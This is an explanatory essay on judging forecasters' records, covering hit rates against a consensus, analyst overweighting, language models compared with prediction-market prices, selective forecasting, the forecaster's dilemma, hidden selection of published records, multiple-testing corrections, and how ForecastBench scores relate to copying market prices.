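Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have a stale or thin consensus mainly when they are new. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten language models' forecasts with the prices of 150 markets on the exchange Kalshi at five points in each market's life. Just after opening, the squared error of the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 17% lower than the market's. Just before closing, it was 83% higher, and all ten models had higher error than the market.

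A late consensus distorts the comparison in the other direction, in favor of the consensus. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares language models with prices on the forecasting site Manifold. The closing price reflects news that the models could not have learned in training, so the study also uses the price on each model's training cutoff date. Compared with the price at the latest cutoff, August 2025, the models' average forecast still had about twice the market's Brier score, so the market's later information cannot explain that gap.

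### Signals with occasional gross mistakes

If errors are normally distributed, the hit rate rises steadily as forecasts move further from the consensus. But it can fall again at large divergences if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large mistakes are more common than a normal distribution allows. Such mistakes can happen when a forecaster misreads the rules for resolving a question or a data feed contains a misplaced decimal point.

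Suppose the signal is normally as accurate as the consensus, but 5% of the time its typical error is ten times as large. The table gives the hit rate for each size of divergence, measured in standard deviations of the consensus's error.

| Divergence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate without gross mistakes | 76% | 92% | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Hit rate with gross mistakes | 76% | 91% | 95% | 87% | 63% | 53% |
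| Share of signals that are gross mistakes | 1% | 2% | 6% | 27% | 77% | 98% |

The mistakes hardly matter for divergences of up to about three standard deviations. Beyond five, nearly every divergence is a mistake, and the call is right close to half the time. A forecaster with such a signal should either investigate the largest divergences before making a call, as StarMine's team does when it screens its candidates by hand, or set an upper threshold as well as a lower one.

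### How analysts weight their own evidence

Chen and Jiang applied their model to 1,367,599 forecasts of quarterly earnings from 5,306 analysts, covering 3,195 companies between 1985 and 2001. Their consensus was an average of the forecasts already published, with more weight on recent ones.

The average hit rate for an analyst following a particular company was about 62%, counting ties as half. If all analysts had the same relative precision, this would correspond to h = 0.14, meaning their private signals had six times the error variance of the consensus. The analysts' published forecasts were more accurate than the consensus about 57% of the time. The model predicts almost the same figure, 56%, for analysts with h = 0.14 who weight their signals efficiently.

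A little of the 62% may have come from the base rate. Earnings fell short of the forecasts by 16 cents a share on average, and about 59% of the forecasts that differed from the consensus were below it. If 60% of outcomes also fell below the consensus, forecasts made with no skill would be on the right side of it 52% of the time.

Researchers can see an analyst's published forecast but not the private signal behind it. Chen and Jiang therefore used two indirect tests of how analysts weight their signals:

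1. They regressed the forecast's error, f − z, on its distance from the consensus, f − c. If analysts weight their signals efficiently, the distance says nothing about the error and the slope is zero. In the model, the slope is 1 − h/k, so a positive slope means too much weight on the signal.
2. They counted how often a forecast overshot, meaning that it erred in the same direction as it had departed from the consensus. Efficient forecasts overshoot half the time, and overweighting makes overshooting more common.

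| | All forecasts | Forecasts above consensus | Forecasts below consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.14 |
| Share that overshot | 50.6% | 67.4% | 41.2% |

Taken literally, a slope of 0.19 means analysts gave their private information about 1.2 times the efficient weight. The slope of 0.75 for forecasts above the consensus implies four times the efficient weight. A forecast becomes less accurate than the consensus once that weight exceeds twice the efficient level. In forecasts below the consensus, analysts gave their private information slightly too little weight.

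The average result is fragile. Barely more than half of the forecasts overshot, and the overall slope changed sign, to −0.17, when Chen and Jiang divided errors and distances by the share price. The difference between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts remained after this scaling, with slopes of 0.95 and −0.59 respectively.

Analysts may exaggerate on purpose. A forecast far from the consensus attracts attention and generates trading commissions. It also makes the analyst look well informed, because people with precise signals depart further from the consensus on average. Chen and Jiang found that among analysts with similar track records, those with less precise signals overweighted them more. They take this as evidence that the exaggeration is deliberate, since analysts who were merely overconfident would not know how good their signals were. The exaggeration also faded as the announcement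 approached. About 80% of forecasts above the consensus overshot when made two years before the announcement, but only about 50% did when made a month before.

A forecaster judged on hit rate has no reason to hold back in this way.

### Shrinking towards the consensus

The remedy for overweighting is shrinkage, which means moving the forecast part of the way back to the consensus. A forecaster with a numerical record can estimate how far to move. For each past question, let D be the signal minus the consensus and R the outcome minus the consensus. The weight on the signal that would have minimised squared error is

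weight = average of (D × R) / average of D²

In Chen and Jiang's model, this ratio approaches h as the record grows. The ratio cannot be calculated from a record of directional calls, which contains only the signs of D and R.

Clements tested a related correction on the 50 most frequent participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1990 and 2017. It adjusted each person's forecasts using only their own earlier forecasts and the outcomes, so the forecasters could have made the same adjustment at the time. The correction greatly reduced lasting differences in accuracy between forecasters, but some people still disagreed with the consensus persistently more than others. Poor use of information therefore does not fully explain why they were contrarian.

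### Language models against market prices

In a prediction market, the consensus is a probability. A forecaster whose probability is above the price is on the right side if the event happens, so the no-skill rate is no longer near 50%. If prices are well calibrated, someone who always pays 10 cents for a contract worth a dollar if the event happens will be right 10% of the time.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a forecaster who is less accurate than the market but still makes money. The price is 50%, the forecast is 90% and the true probability is 60%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25. But a contract that costs 50 cents pays 60 cents on average, so buying it is profitable.

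The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let f be the forecast, m the market price and o the outcome (1 or 0), and suppose the forecaster buys f − m contracts, with a negative number meaning a bet against the event. The profit is (f − m)(o − m), and

2 × profit = [(m − o)² − (f − o)²] + (f − m)²

The square brackets contain the forecaster's advantage in squared error. If that advantage is negative, the bet can still make money as long as the squared divergence is larger than the shortfall. In simulated betting by Gu and colleagues, one version of GPT-5.5 lost 15 cents per dollar staked through lower accuracy and gained 32 cents through divergence, for a return of 17%. The uncertainty range for that return is 2% to 33%, and the simulation assumes that the bets do not move the price.

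Results from Lee and colleagues show the same gap between direction and accuracy. On markets priced below 10% or above 90%, Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed with the price by more than 20 points in 81 forecasts and was on the right side in only 20% of them. The prices implied it would be right less than 10% of the time, so its disagreements probably contained some information, yet its squared error was 72% higher than the market's. On markets priced between 40% and 60%, disagreements of that size were right 81% of the time, and Claude was also more accurate than the market. These figures are rough because several forecasts can come from the same market.

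A forecaster that is less accurate than the consensus can still improve it. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several language-model agents search the news and forecast separately, and a supervising agent resolves their disagreements. They tested it on 322 actively traded markets at five dates each, without showing it the prices. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. An average weighted 33% to the system and 67% to the price scored 0.106, about 4% better than the price alone.

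On 76 market questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097. The best average of the two gave the system 87% of the weight and scored 0.079, so adding the market price did not help. With so few questions, though, the plausible range for that weight was 42% to 100%.

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) ask separately whether a model should replace an existing forecast and whether it can improve one. A hit rate does not distinguish the two. They gave four open-weight models 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. The best model's squared error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts. Combining the models with the existing forecasts still gave an error 3.4% lower than that of the existing forecasts alone, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 4.9%.

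Tiwari and colleagues estimated the weights only from questions that had already resolved. Because some sources had few of these, they blended each source's own weights with the overall ones, counting both equally when a source had 50 resolved questions. The combined weight on the models averaged 20% in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 3% in the quarter with the most. When a model was given the existing forecast before making its own, the improvement it could add fell by about half, which is expected if its errors became more like the consensus's. The combination again did better on a later set of 1,173 questions, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

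Other work also favours small corrections. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studies markets where traders bet on which words companies will use in their earnings calls, and finds that a cautious mixture of the market price and a language model's estimate consistently predicts better than the price alone.

Some newer models now beat the market on their own. Gu and colleagues tested 18 model versions and found that five had a clearly lower squared error than the market, including versions of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also measured how often models in an earlier set were on the right side of the market price. For seven models they call "brittle", including GPT-5.2, this rate fell from over 50% to below 30% as the model's distance from the price approached 50 points.

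Gross mistakes could produce such a fall, but it could also happen because large divergences usually favour the side that the market thinks less likely. For example, a forecast can be 50 points above the price only if the price is 50% or lower. For Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the rate stayed roughly flat, which suggests that their advantage over the price grew with the divergence. The evidence is thin, because they differed from the price by more than 25 points in only about 3% to 5% of their forecasts.

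## What changes when a forecaster speaks only on some questions?

A hit rate covers only the questions on which a forecaster made a call, so it depends on how she chose them. Suppose she announces in January that she will make calls only on software benchmarks. Her hit rate at the end of the year is valid for software benchmarks, but it can't be compared directly with the record of somebody who answered questions about robotics. The same is true if she chooses questions by her own confidence or by the size of the divergence from the consensus, which raises the hit rate even when the signal is poor. She can legitimately base her choice on anything she knew beforehand, but the choice changes what the hit rate measures.

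Choosing questions by their outcome biases the score. Leaving out failed calls is the crudest way to do this, but scoring only the questions on which AI progressed faster than the consensus expected is also a mistake. In the ten-call example, the outcome beat the consensus on nine of the ten called questions, and the forecaster was right on eight of those nine. A scorer who counted only those nine would report 89% instead of 80%, and would give 100% to anyone who always said "faster".

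### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) examines what happens when people check forecasts only after something extreme. If forecasters expect scrutiny only after a catastrophe, their best strategy is to predict one every time. Italy, for example, put a group of seismologists on trial for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

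Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. One forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it, which is the best possible forecast. Another always forecasts zero, the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it.

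| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes, despite having no idea which outcomes would be large. Very large outcomes usually combine a fairly high predictable part with a good deal of luck. When the outcome is 2, for example, the predictable part averages only 0.67. The best possible forecast is then 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist's is 1.17 too high, which is closer.

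Sorting the same cases by forecast shows the extremist's error. The outcome averages 1 when the extremist forecasts 3.5, and it also averages 1 when the best forecaster forecasts 1. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) therefore recommends grouping forecasts by the value predicted and averaging the outcomes within each group. For directional calls, this means counting how many of the "faster" calls came true, then doing the same for "slower".

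The problem also appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011, using a score that extends the Brier score to forecasts of a whole range of values, where lower is again better. For growth four quarters ahead, a model whose parameters change over time scored 0.329 and a simpler one with fixed parameters scored 0.359. In quarters when growth fell below 0.1%, the simpler model did better, scoring 0.870 against 0.970. Those were only about a tenth of the quarters, so chance may have contributed. More strangely, in the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

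The reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the predictable part accounts for most of the variation, the best forecaster also scores best on extreme outcomes. The risk of a reversal is greatest where luck matters most, which is also where readers have the most trouble recognising skill.

Scoring forecasts only when a particular outcome occurs also gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, even under a proper scoring rule. If a scorer computes Brier scores only for events that happened, someone who believes an event is 30% likely gets the best score by reporting 100%, because that forecast scores perfectly if the event happens and is ignored otherwise.

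### Outcomes that nobody followed up

Medical researchers face a similar problem when doctors follow up only the patients who test positive. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 60 of them and for 50 healthy patients. Doctors who examine only the 110 positives will find that about 55% of them are ill, but won't learn that the test missed 40 people with the disease.

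Checking some of the negatives helps, but the doctors have to allow for how few they checked. If they examine one in ten, they should find about four of the 40 missed cases. If they counted each of those cases once, they would conclude that the test catches 60 out of 64 cases, or 94%. Counting each of the four ten times gives the true figure, 60%.

Like the doctors who examined only the positives, a reader who sees only a forecaster's calls can compute the hit rate, which is the share of calls that came true, but not the share of surprises that the forecaster caught. In the ten-call example, the forecaster caught eight of the 35 outcomes that beat the consensus, and 26 of those 35 were among the 40 uncalled questions. If none of the uncalled outcomes had beaten the consensus, the forecaster would have caught eight of nine. In a larger pool with 300 such outcomes, the share would be under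 3%. The hit rate is 80% in all three cases.

Unlike patients' outcomes, the outcomes of most forecast questions become public whether or not anyone made a call. A reader can look up the outcomes of questions the forecaster skipped without the forecaster's help, provided it is clear which questions belong in the pool. Otherwise, the forecaster can argue afterwards for a narrow pool and a critic for a wide one.

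The share of surprises caught is also a poor score by itself, because it counts only the questions where a surprise occurred. A forecaster who always says "faster" catches 100% of the outcomes that beat the consensus. This share needs to be paired with the share of false alarms, as in Peirce's skill score.

### Was there skill in the choice of questions?

Always saying "faster" on the same ten questions would have scored nine, one more than the forecaster, so any skill in this record must be in the choice of questions.

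| | Outcome beat the consensus | Outcome fell short | Share that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Not called | 26 | 14 | 65% |

The gap of 25 percentage points looks large. To see how often luck would produce it, suppose the forecaster had drawn ten questions blindly from the 50, of which 35 beat the consensus. The probability of drawing at least nine of those 35 is

[C(35, 9) × C(15, 1) + C(35, 10)] / C(50, 10) = 0.12

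A gap at least this large would therefore arise by chance about 12% of the time. That is weak evidence of skill, even though the test counts the question called "slower" in the forecaster's favour. A stricter test compares the nine questions called "faster", where eight outcomes beat the consensus, with the other 41, where 27 did. A result at least this good would arise by chance 17% of the time.

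Even a gap too large to be chance would not show what the forecaster knew. Suppose 20 of the 50 questions were about software, and the forecaster made all ten calls on those 20. Suppose also that the outcome beat the consensus on nine of the ten called software questions and on nine of the ten uncalled ones. The forecaster would have known that the consensus was too low on software, but not which software questions would be exceptions. A reader could apply that insight without buying more calls. Comparing called and uncalled questions of the same type separates these two kinds of knowledge, but ten calls rarely provide enough data.

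### Plotting error against coverage

Computer scientists have studied the same trade-off in classifiers that may decline to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes such a system as having one part that gives an answer and another that decides whether to release it, usually by comparing a measure of uncertainty with a threshold. Selective risk is the average error on the cases the system answers. A stricter threshold can lower this risk, but it leaves more cases unanswered.

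Because one threshold gives only one point, researchers plot a whole curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a study of software that reads cervical smears and defers the doubtful ones, draws it like this:

1. Record an answer and a confidence for every case, including those the system would normally defer.
2. Sort the cases from most to least confident.
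3. Compute the error rate for the most confident case alone, then for the top two, and so on until every case is included.
4. Plot each error rate against the share of cases it covers.

If the system abstained at random, the curve of error rate against coverage would be flat at the overall error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out. If its confidence is informative, the error rate falls as coverage shrinks. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. They can also fix an acceptable error rate and count how many cases the system can answer without exceeding it. For numerical forecasts, mean squared error can replace the error rate, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021).

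The ten-call forecaster supplies one point on such a curve, an error of 20% at a coverage of 20%. Another forecaster, with an error of 27% at a coverage of 50%, could have identical evidence and a higher error only because they call more questions. Both points lie on the same curve in the earlier model of an unbiased consensus, where a signal with a relative precision of 0.2 gives an error of about 35% when the forecaster calls every question, 27% when they call the half with the largest divergences, and 20% when they call the top fifth.

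The rule "always faster" gives a simple check on the forecaster's choice of questions. The rule is wrong on 30% of all 50 questions, and it would average the same error rate on questions chosen at random. On the ten questions the forecaster picked, it is wrong on only 10%. This check is equivalent to comparing called with uncalled questions, so the result has the same 12% probability of arising by luck.

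A full curve needs a forecast and a confidence for every question in the pool, which selective forecasters don't publish. The confidence must also be recorded before the outcome, because a forecaster who fills in the uncalled questions afterwards can easily remember being unsure about the ones that went badly, even if they weren't.

When a forecaster abstains, the user can still use the consensus forecast if one is available. Lee and colleagues suggest treating a language model's work on prediction markets as a choice among forecasting immediately, searching for information first, and deferring to the market price. They argue that the trade-off between coverage and error may matter more for decisions than an average score over all questions.

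### A language model that picked its moments

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this idea. Its system, built around OpenAI's GPT-4, searched the news, summarised the articles it found and combined six forecasts. The test covered 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, at up to five simulated dates per question, and compared the system's forecasts with each platform's combined crowd forecast.

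Over all questions, the crowd was clearly better, with a Brier score of 0.149 against the system's 0.179. Halawi and colleagues then let the system answer only under three conditions:

- the crowd's probability was between 30% and 70%
- the date was one of the first three of the five
- the search had found at least five relevant articles.

All three conditions could be checked before the outcome, and the researchers had found them on a separate set of 840 older questions.

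| Condition | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Share of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 0.149 | 100% |
| Crowd uncertain | 0.238 | 0.240 | 51% |
| At least five articles | 0.175 | 0.142 | 84% |
| All three | 0.240 | 0.247 | 22% |

The system beat the crowd when all three conditions held, which happened on 22% of the forecasts and 43% of the questions. The system's score was much worse than before because the conditions selected hard questions. Both scores were close to 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, so neither the system nor the crowd knew much about these questions. Selection helped the system because it favored questions where the crowd was weakest.

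The lead of 0.007 is about one and a half standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two, and Halawi and colleagues warn that their standard errors are probably too small. Most of the system's advantage on the older questions also disappeared on the new ones. When the crowd was uncertain, the system had led with a score of 0.199 against the crowd's 0.246 on the older questions, but only 0.238 against 0.240 on the new ones. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers choose a rule because it worked well on past data.

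The practical gain was also small. Using the system when all three conditions held and the crowd everywhere else would have improved on the crowd's overall score by roughly 0.22 × 0.007, or 0.0015, which is about 1%. When the conditions held, a plain average of the system and the crowd scored 0.237, better than either alone.

### Economists who predicted the extremes

Selecting forecasters by their most impressive successes can pick out the worst ones. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, examined forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 in the Wall Street Journal's survey, which asked about 50 economists every six months to forecast growth, inflation, unemployment and other figures. According to Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, they counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the economists' average forecast, and compared each economist's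 record on extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy.

Economists who correctly predicted a larger number of extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The one with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to Denrell (2013), *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. The economist Sung Won Sohn came first in one ranking after correctly predicting high inflation, partly because a jeans maker he visited couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rankings, he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

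The model of signal and consensus from the previous section shows how this can happen. If the signal has nine times the consensus's error variance, a forecaster who weights it efficiently moves only a tenth of the way from the consensus towards it. A forecast or outcome counts as extreme here if it lies more than two standard deviations of the consensus's error from the consensus. The efficient forecaster practically never makes an extreme forecast, while a forecaster who publishes the raw signal makes one about half the time. The raw-signal forecaster predicts about 55% of the extreme outcomes, and the efficient forecaster predicts practically none. But only about 5% of the raw-signal forecaster's extreme forecasts are followed by an extreme outcome on the same side, and that forecaster's mean squared error is ten times the efficient forecaster's.

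The trading blog Daily Speculations objects that three years of data is very little, and that the result is close to automatic because people who stray far from the average will score high on both the measure of extreme success and average forecast error. It reports a correlation of 0.53 between the two. The complaint about the sample is fair, but the near-automatic link is much of what Denrell and Fang wanted to show. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* also derives the link from a formal model and reports two laboratory experiments consistent with it.

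It is less certain that the economists had poor judgement. Denrell says he and Fang chose the survey because its participants had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), which studied the same panel from 1982 to 2002, found signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. This would make sense if independents gain more from the publicity of being right when everyone else is wrong. An economist who exaggerates for attention may know what the efficient forecast is, but the user gets a bad forecast whether the cause is exaggeration or poor judgement.

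Keohane applies the finding to Nouriel Roubini, who became famous for predicting the American housing crash and recession. In 2009 Roubini said oil would stay below $40 all year, and it ended the year just under $80. He also said the S&P 500 would fall below 600, and it closed above 1,115. These misses show that one great success does not guarantee another. But they are weak evidence of Roubini's average accuracy, because Keohane picked them after the outcomes were known, just as Roubini's admirers had picked the crash.

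Denrell and Fang's result applies most directly to reputations built on a few memorable successes. A complete list of directional calls is safer because it also includes the failures.

### When a selective forecaster is worth having

Nobody can know something useful about every question. A forecaster who has studied software benchmarks but not robotics gives readers nothing by guessing about robots, and a rule that forced everyone to answer everything would add noise to good records. Forecasting platforms generally let people choose their questions, and the choices may themselves contain information. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) points out that the usual scores ignore these choices, and investigates whether good and bad forecasters choose differently and whether a scorer could use the difference to estimate ability.

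Some users need only the calls. Suppose acting on a call costs half a unit, and the user then gains one unit if the call is right and loses one if it is wrong. In the ten-call example:

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Cost of acting | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecaster's ten calls | 8 | 2 | 5 | +1 |
| Say "faster" on all 50 questions | 35 | 15 | 25 | −5 |
| Say "faster" on the forecaster's ten questions | 9 | 1 | 5 | +3 |

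Following the forecaster beats acting on all 50 questions because it avoids the cost of 40 weaker bets. The user would have done better still by acting on the forecaster's choice of questions but ignoring the directions. Whether this would work again depends on whether the forecaster chose the questions by skill or luck, and on whether the forecaster keeps choosing the same way. If acting cost nothing, "faster" on all 50 questions would produce a net gain of 20, compared with the forecaster's six.

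Other users need to know about the surprises the forecaster missed. A government office that wants warning whenever AI is about to progress faster than expected would have received a correct call for eight of the 35 such outcomes and no useful warning for the other 27. The office would also need to know why the forecaster had made no call on a question. The absence of a call would be mildly reassuring if the forecaster had studied the question and found no reason to disagree with the consensus, but uninformative if the forecaster had never looked at it.

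## How many records were tried before the good one was shown?

Forecasters can also choose which calls, rules or records to publish after the outcomes are known. Some records look good by luck, and the more records there are to choose from, the better the best one tends to look.

Suppose 200 people each toss a coin for ten questions, calling "faster" for heads and "slower" for tails. Each has a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more right, so about 11 of them will do at least as well as the ten-call forecaster. The chance that at least one person gets all ten right is 18%. If all 200 instead always say "faster", each on a separate set of ten questions where "faster" is right 70% of the time, about 77 will get eight or more right.

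### Calls and signals that nobody reports

A forecaster who makes 16 calls and gets eight right has a hit rate of 50%. If six of the wrong calls go unmentioned, the record becomes eight out of ten, or 80%. This can happen without dishonesty, because people remember their successes better and may easily decide afterwards that a failed call was only a passing remark.

Forecasters can also drop whole signals. Suppose someone tests several worthless signals on ten questions each and publishes only the best result. If the signals are independent, the chance that at least one gets eight or more questions right is 25% with five signals and over 50% with 13.

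AI developers have done something similar on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes. Some could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best. In a simulation that started from an average score of 1,200, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing.

Readers rarely know how many attempts went unpublished, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden tries there could have been with the result still significant. If directional calls are compared with coin flips and a 5% chance of a false success is allowed, ten hits out of ten would still be significant as the best of up to 52 independent records, and nine out of ten as the best of up to four. Eight out of ten is not significant even without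 hidden tries, because a coin would do at least that well 5.5% of the time.

Similar attempts require a smaller correction than the same number of independent ones. Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model before one release, and Yang and Chen use that number as an illustration. In their scenarios, 27 variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. A forecaster's signals also require a smaller correction if they all draw on the same news.

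### Choosing the threshold afterwards

A forecaster may set a high threshold in advance, but trying several thresholds on one record and reporting the best creates extra chances of success. Suppose a forecaster with no skill tries five thresholds, which produce 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 calls, and tests each set of calls at the 5% level. If the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be

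1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

But the sets overlap. All ten calls that pass the strictest threshold also pass the next one, and 40 of the 50 calls at the loosest threshold also pass the one above it, so the five hit rates tend to be high or low together. With a normal approximation, the chance of a false success is about 13%, which is lower than 23% but still more than double the 5% that the forecaster would report.

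A finer search produces more false positives. *A Model-free Approach for Testing Association* (2020) examines what happens when researchers divide a continuous measurement into "high" and "low" at whichever point gives the strongest result. In a simulation, searching for the best dividing point raised the false-positive rate from 5% for each test to 32% overall.

The remedy is to choose the threshold on old questions and score it on new ones. Halawi and colleagues did this with their three conditions for using a language model, and most of the model's advantage over the crowd disappeared.

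### Forecasters who are known because they won

Even if every forecaster reports honestly, readers mostly hear about the successful ones. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), a developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi. This made the news because it was the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. Preseen's tournament results are better evidence because the company entered before anyone knew who would win. Its two bots came second and fifth out of 173 on the forecasting platform Metaculus in spring 2026.

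Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, examined 1.54 million accounts on the prediction market Polymarket. About 69% had lost money, and the top 1% had made 89% of all the profits. Ranking accounts by profit can't by itself separate skill from luck. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found that traders' monthly results were modestly persistent, but warned that this persistence may come from how the sample was selected.

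Some traders are probably skilled. According to the Jerusalem Post, a working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues attributes most of the movement of Polymarket prices towards the right answer to roughly 3% of traders. If skilled forecasters are that rare, most of the impressive short records belong to lucky people. Suppose six of the 200 forecasters have a true hit rate of 80% and the other 194 toss coins. About four of the six will get at least eight hits out of ten, but so will about 11 of the coin tossers. A reader who picks one of these 15 at random has a 28% chance of finding a skilled forecaster.

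### Correcting for the number of tries

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five tests and a 5% level, a result counts as significant only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least that good by luck) is 0.01 or less. This keeps the chance of any false success at 5% or below, whether or not the tests are related.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It aims to keep false successes to an expected 5% of the results declared successful:

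1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit, which is its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit.
4. Accept that result and every one ranked above it.

For example, suppose a forecaster tests five signals.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
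| 2 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Four signals pass at the 5% level without a correction, three pass under Benjamini-Hochberg, and one passes under Bonferroni. Bonferroni suits a reader who is about to rely on a single signal, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits one who wants a shortlist for further testing and can tolerate a few false positives.

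Neither correction helps if the p-values are wrong, which can happen when a trader's 20 bets are all on one election and tend to win or lose together. In simulations by Jia and Sun, 12.5% to 39.4% of the accounts identified as skilled were false discoveries when the test treated related bets as independent. Accounting for the relationship between bets and using a stricter variant of Benjamini-Hochberg reduced the share to between 0.4% and 0.6%.

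A hypothesis needs no such correction if whoever named it hadn't seen the results used to test it. The correction accounts for searching through results to find a good record. Somebody who picks one of the 200 coin tossers before seeing any results has a 5.5% chance of picking one with eight or more hits, while somebody who looks through all the results first is almost certain to find one.

### What ForecastBench scores measure

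ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares hundreds of forecasters at once. It releases a new round of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are generated from data series such as share prices, and half are "market questions" taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that models on the main leaderboard are shown the market's forecast for each market question, typically as it stood ten days before their own forecasts are due.

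A model can score well by copying the prices it is shown. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score that a forecaster would get for copying every price. ForecastBench computes its market score in three steps:

1. Subtract the market's Brier score on the due date from the forecaster's Brier score on the same questions. A negative result means the forecaster did better than the market.
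2. Add the market's average Brier score over all market questions, which was 0.0769 on August 11, 2026.
3. Convert the result to the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √score), where higher is better.

The price shown to forecasters was ten days older than the due-date price, and its Brier score was 0.0076 worse. Copying it would therefore score

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.9

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than this. FRI's own baseline models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged. The superforecasters scored 75.6, and the top AI system, from Cassi AI, scored 76.6.

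The copied-price score varies between question sets. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a score of about 81.5 on another set of ForecastBench questions. Scores from different dates also aren't comparable. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because the average in step 2 had risen. That rise doesn't change the ranking on a given date, but it makes the gaps between entries look smaller.

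### 527 entries against the market

Dominus then tested whether each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions was better or worse than the market. For each entry, Dominus randomly resampled that entry's questions 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, to see how much its average score could vary by chance.

After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The correction hardly matters when testing for worse entries because so many did poorly. The limit for the 442nd p-value is 442 × 0.05/527 = 0.042, close to the uncorrected 0.05. When testing for better entries, the limit for the best one is 0.05/527, or about 0.0001.

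Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were given, but it tested them against the later, more accurate due-date price. An entry that perfectly copied the price it was given would be expected to lose this test by 0.0076, and with enough questions that loss would be statistically significant. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the price they were given. The comparison with the copied-price score of 70.9 avoids this problem but doesn't account for chance.

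Two entries were significantly better than the market before the correction.

| | Brier score advantage over the market | 95% interval | Uncorrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 |

Two entries looked significantly better than the market, which is about what chance would produce. The other 88 were not clearly better or worse. If all 90 were exactly as good as the market, we would expect about 2.2 of them to look significantly better.

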